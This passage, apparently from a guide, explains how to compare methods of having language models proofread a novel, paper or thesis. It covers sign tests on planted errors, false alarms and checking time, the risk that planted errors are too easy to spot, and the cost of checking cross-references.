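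There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sequences of 16 tosses. The number with at most three heads is 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697. A split this uneven in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the count is doubled:

*p* = 2 × 697 / 65,536 ≈ 0.02

If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time. If one of the 13 errors had gone the other way, the split would have been 12 to 4 and *p* about 0.08.

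The author has to record which method found each error, because the totals alone aren't enough for this test. If the methods had found the same 28 and 18 errors in total but only 8 in common, 20 would have been found only by the chapter reviews and 10 only by the single pass, and *p* would be about 0.10.

The chapter reviews' advantage in this example comes entirely from local errors, where the split is 12 to 1 and *p* is about 0.003. For cross-passage errors, the split of 1 to 2 is almost no evidence of which method is better. Together the methods found 31 of the 40 errors, which is a reason to keep both.

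The test also treats the errors as independent, but a model that stops too early may miss several errors in the same chapter. The author could give both methods about the same budget by combining four single passes, which together cost $5.44, close to the total for the fact list and chapter reviews.

Small error counts can be misleading. Tech Stackups' *LLMs for Technical Editing* tested models on an article in which an editor had planted 23 errors. Claude Fable 5 found 21 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 16. According to the published answer key, Fable found every error that Opus found, plus five more. A 5-to-0 split gives a *p* of about 0.06, so even this lead could plausibly be chance.

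The same test shows why the author should decide beforehand what counts as finding an error. The editor had changed "it's" to "they're", so the pronoun no longer agreed with its noun. Both models commented on that word but objected only to its curly apostrophe, so the editor rightly counted this as a miss. It also helps if the person marking the results doesn't know which method produced each comment.

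### Counting false alarms and time

A method can find more planted errors simply by making more comments. The author therefore has to check the other comments too, some of which will be about real faults that nobody planted. At three minutes per comment, as before, the results might be:

| | Single pass | Chapter reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 18 | 28 |
| Other real faults found | 62 | 112 |
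| False alarms | 20 | 100 |
| Precision | 80% | 58% |
| Time to check all comments | 5 hours | 12 hours |

The chapter reviews find 60 more real faults but take seven more hours to check, or seven minutes for each additional fault. That time is well spent if the faults would confuse readers, but perhaps not if most are optional commas. The author's time is probably worth far more than the $15.93 spent on tokens.

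### Planted errors may be too easy

A method that scores well on planted errors may find fewer real ones. Teo and colleagues had people judge 50 of the contradictions GPT-4.1 wrote for their test. The raters said 34% didn't flow naturally with the surrounding text, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A model may therefore catch a planted error by noticing the awkward transition, without understanding the contradiction.

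AI Reviewer, one of the review systems Teo and colleagues tested, found 6.5% of all the planted contradictions and 9.0% of the real errors in withdrawn papers, even by the strict rule. This result doesn't fit their claim that all the systems did worse on real errors than on planted ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the withdrawn papers came largely from mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in papers on artificial intelligence.

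Awkwardly worded errors could also distort the comparison between methods. If the sentence with the wrong eye colour reads strangely, a model can flag it without using the earlier description. This makes a cross-passage error partly local, which favours the chapter reviews.

The best errors to plant are real ones that an editor or early reader found in a previous draft. If there aren't enough of these, the author can make up the rest, changing as few words as possible and rereading each altered paragraph aloud. To check the 16 cross-passage errors, a friend can read the 16 altered paragraphs mixed with 16 untouched ones and guess which are which. Guessing at random would get about 16 right, with only a 2.5% chance of getting 22 or more, so the planted errors need rewording if the friend does that well.

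### A 10-page paper

A 10-page paper of about 6,000 words has 8,000 tokens, as many as two chapters of the novel. The author can skip the fact list, because the whole paper fits easily into every request. The check in step 1 only needs to confirm that the tables, figures and footnotes arrived.

A single pass with detailed instructions is a sensible start. It costs about $0.26 with 5,000 tokens of output, so the author can easily repeat it. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Academics Should Use AI for Writing*, an academic got detailed feedback on a paper from ChatGPT, revised the paper and asked again. The second round brought another "deluge of comments", most of them correct. Some may have been about newly written text, but it is still worth repeating the review until most new comments are trivial or wrong.

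Forty planted errors, or four per page, would be too many for such a short text. Ten would be more realistic, but then even a 5 to 0 split between two methods would only reach *p* = 0.06. Researchers who want to compare methods should combine results from several papers.

### A thesis with many cross-references

A thesis needs the full plan, plus a check of its cross-references after the structure is final and again after the patches. Ordinary software can check whether Section 4.2 exists, so a model is more useful for judging whether that section supports the sentence that refers to it.

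Checking a small sample of links and cross-references is unlikely to find errors when few of them are wrong. NR, an author who published a conversation with Claude about checking a book, expected fewer than 1% of the links and cross-references to be wrong. If a thesis has 400 cross-references and four are wrong, a random sample of 20 has less than a one in five chance of including any of the four.

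A program can instead extract each sentence that contains a cross-reference, along with the passage it refers to. This is feasible even when the manuscript is in several files, since an author writing for IT Revolution built a tool that pulls chosen chapters, sections or outlines from a book spread over several Google Docs. If each pair of passages has 600 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens about it, checking all 400 pairs costs about $2.72.

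Most of the warnings may still be false alarms, because so few of the references are bad. If the model flags all four bad references but also flags 5% of the 396 good ones, it will raise about 20 false alarms, and only one warning in six will be correct. Checking those 24 warnings at three minutes each takes a little over an hour, compared with 20 hours for all 400 references.
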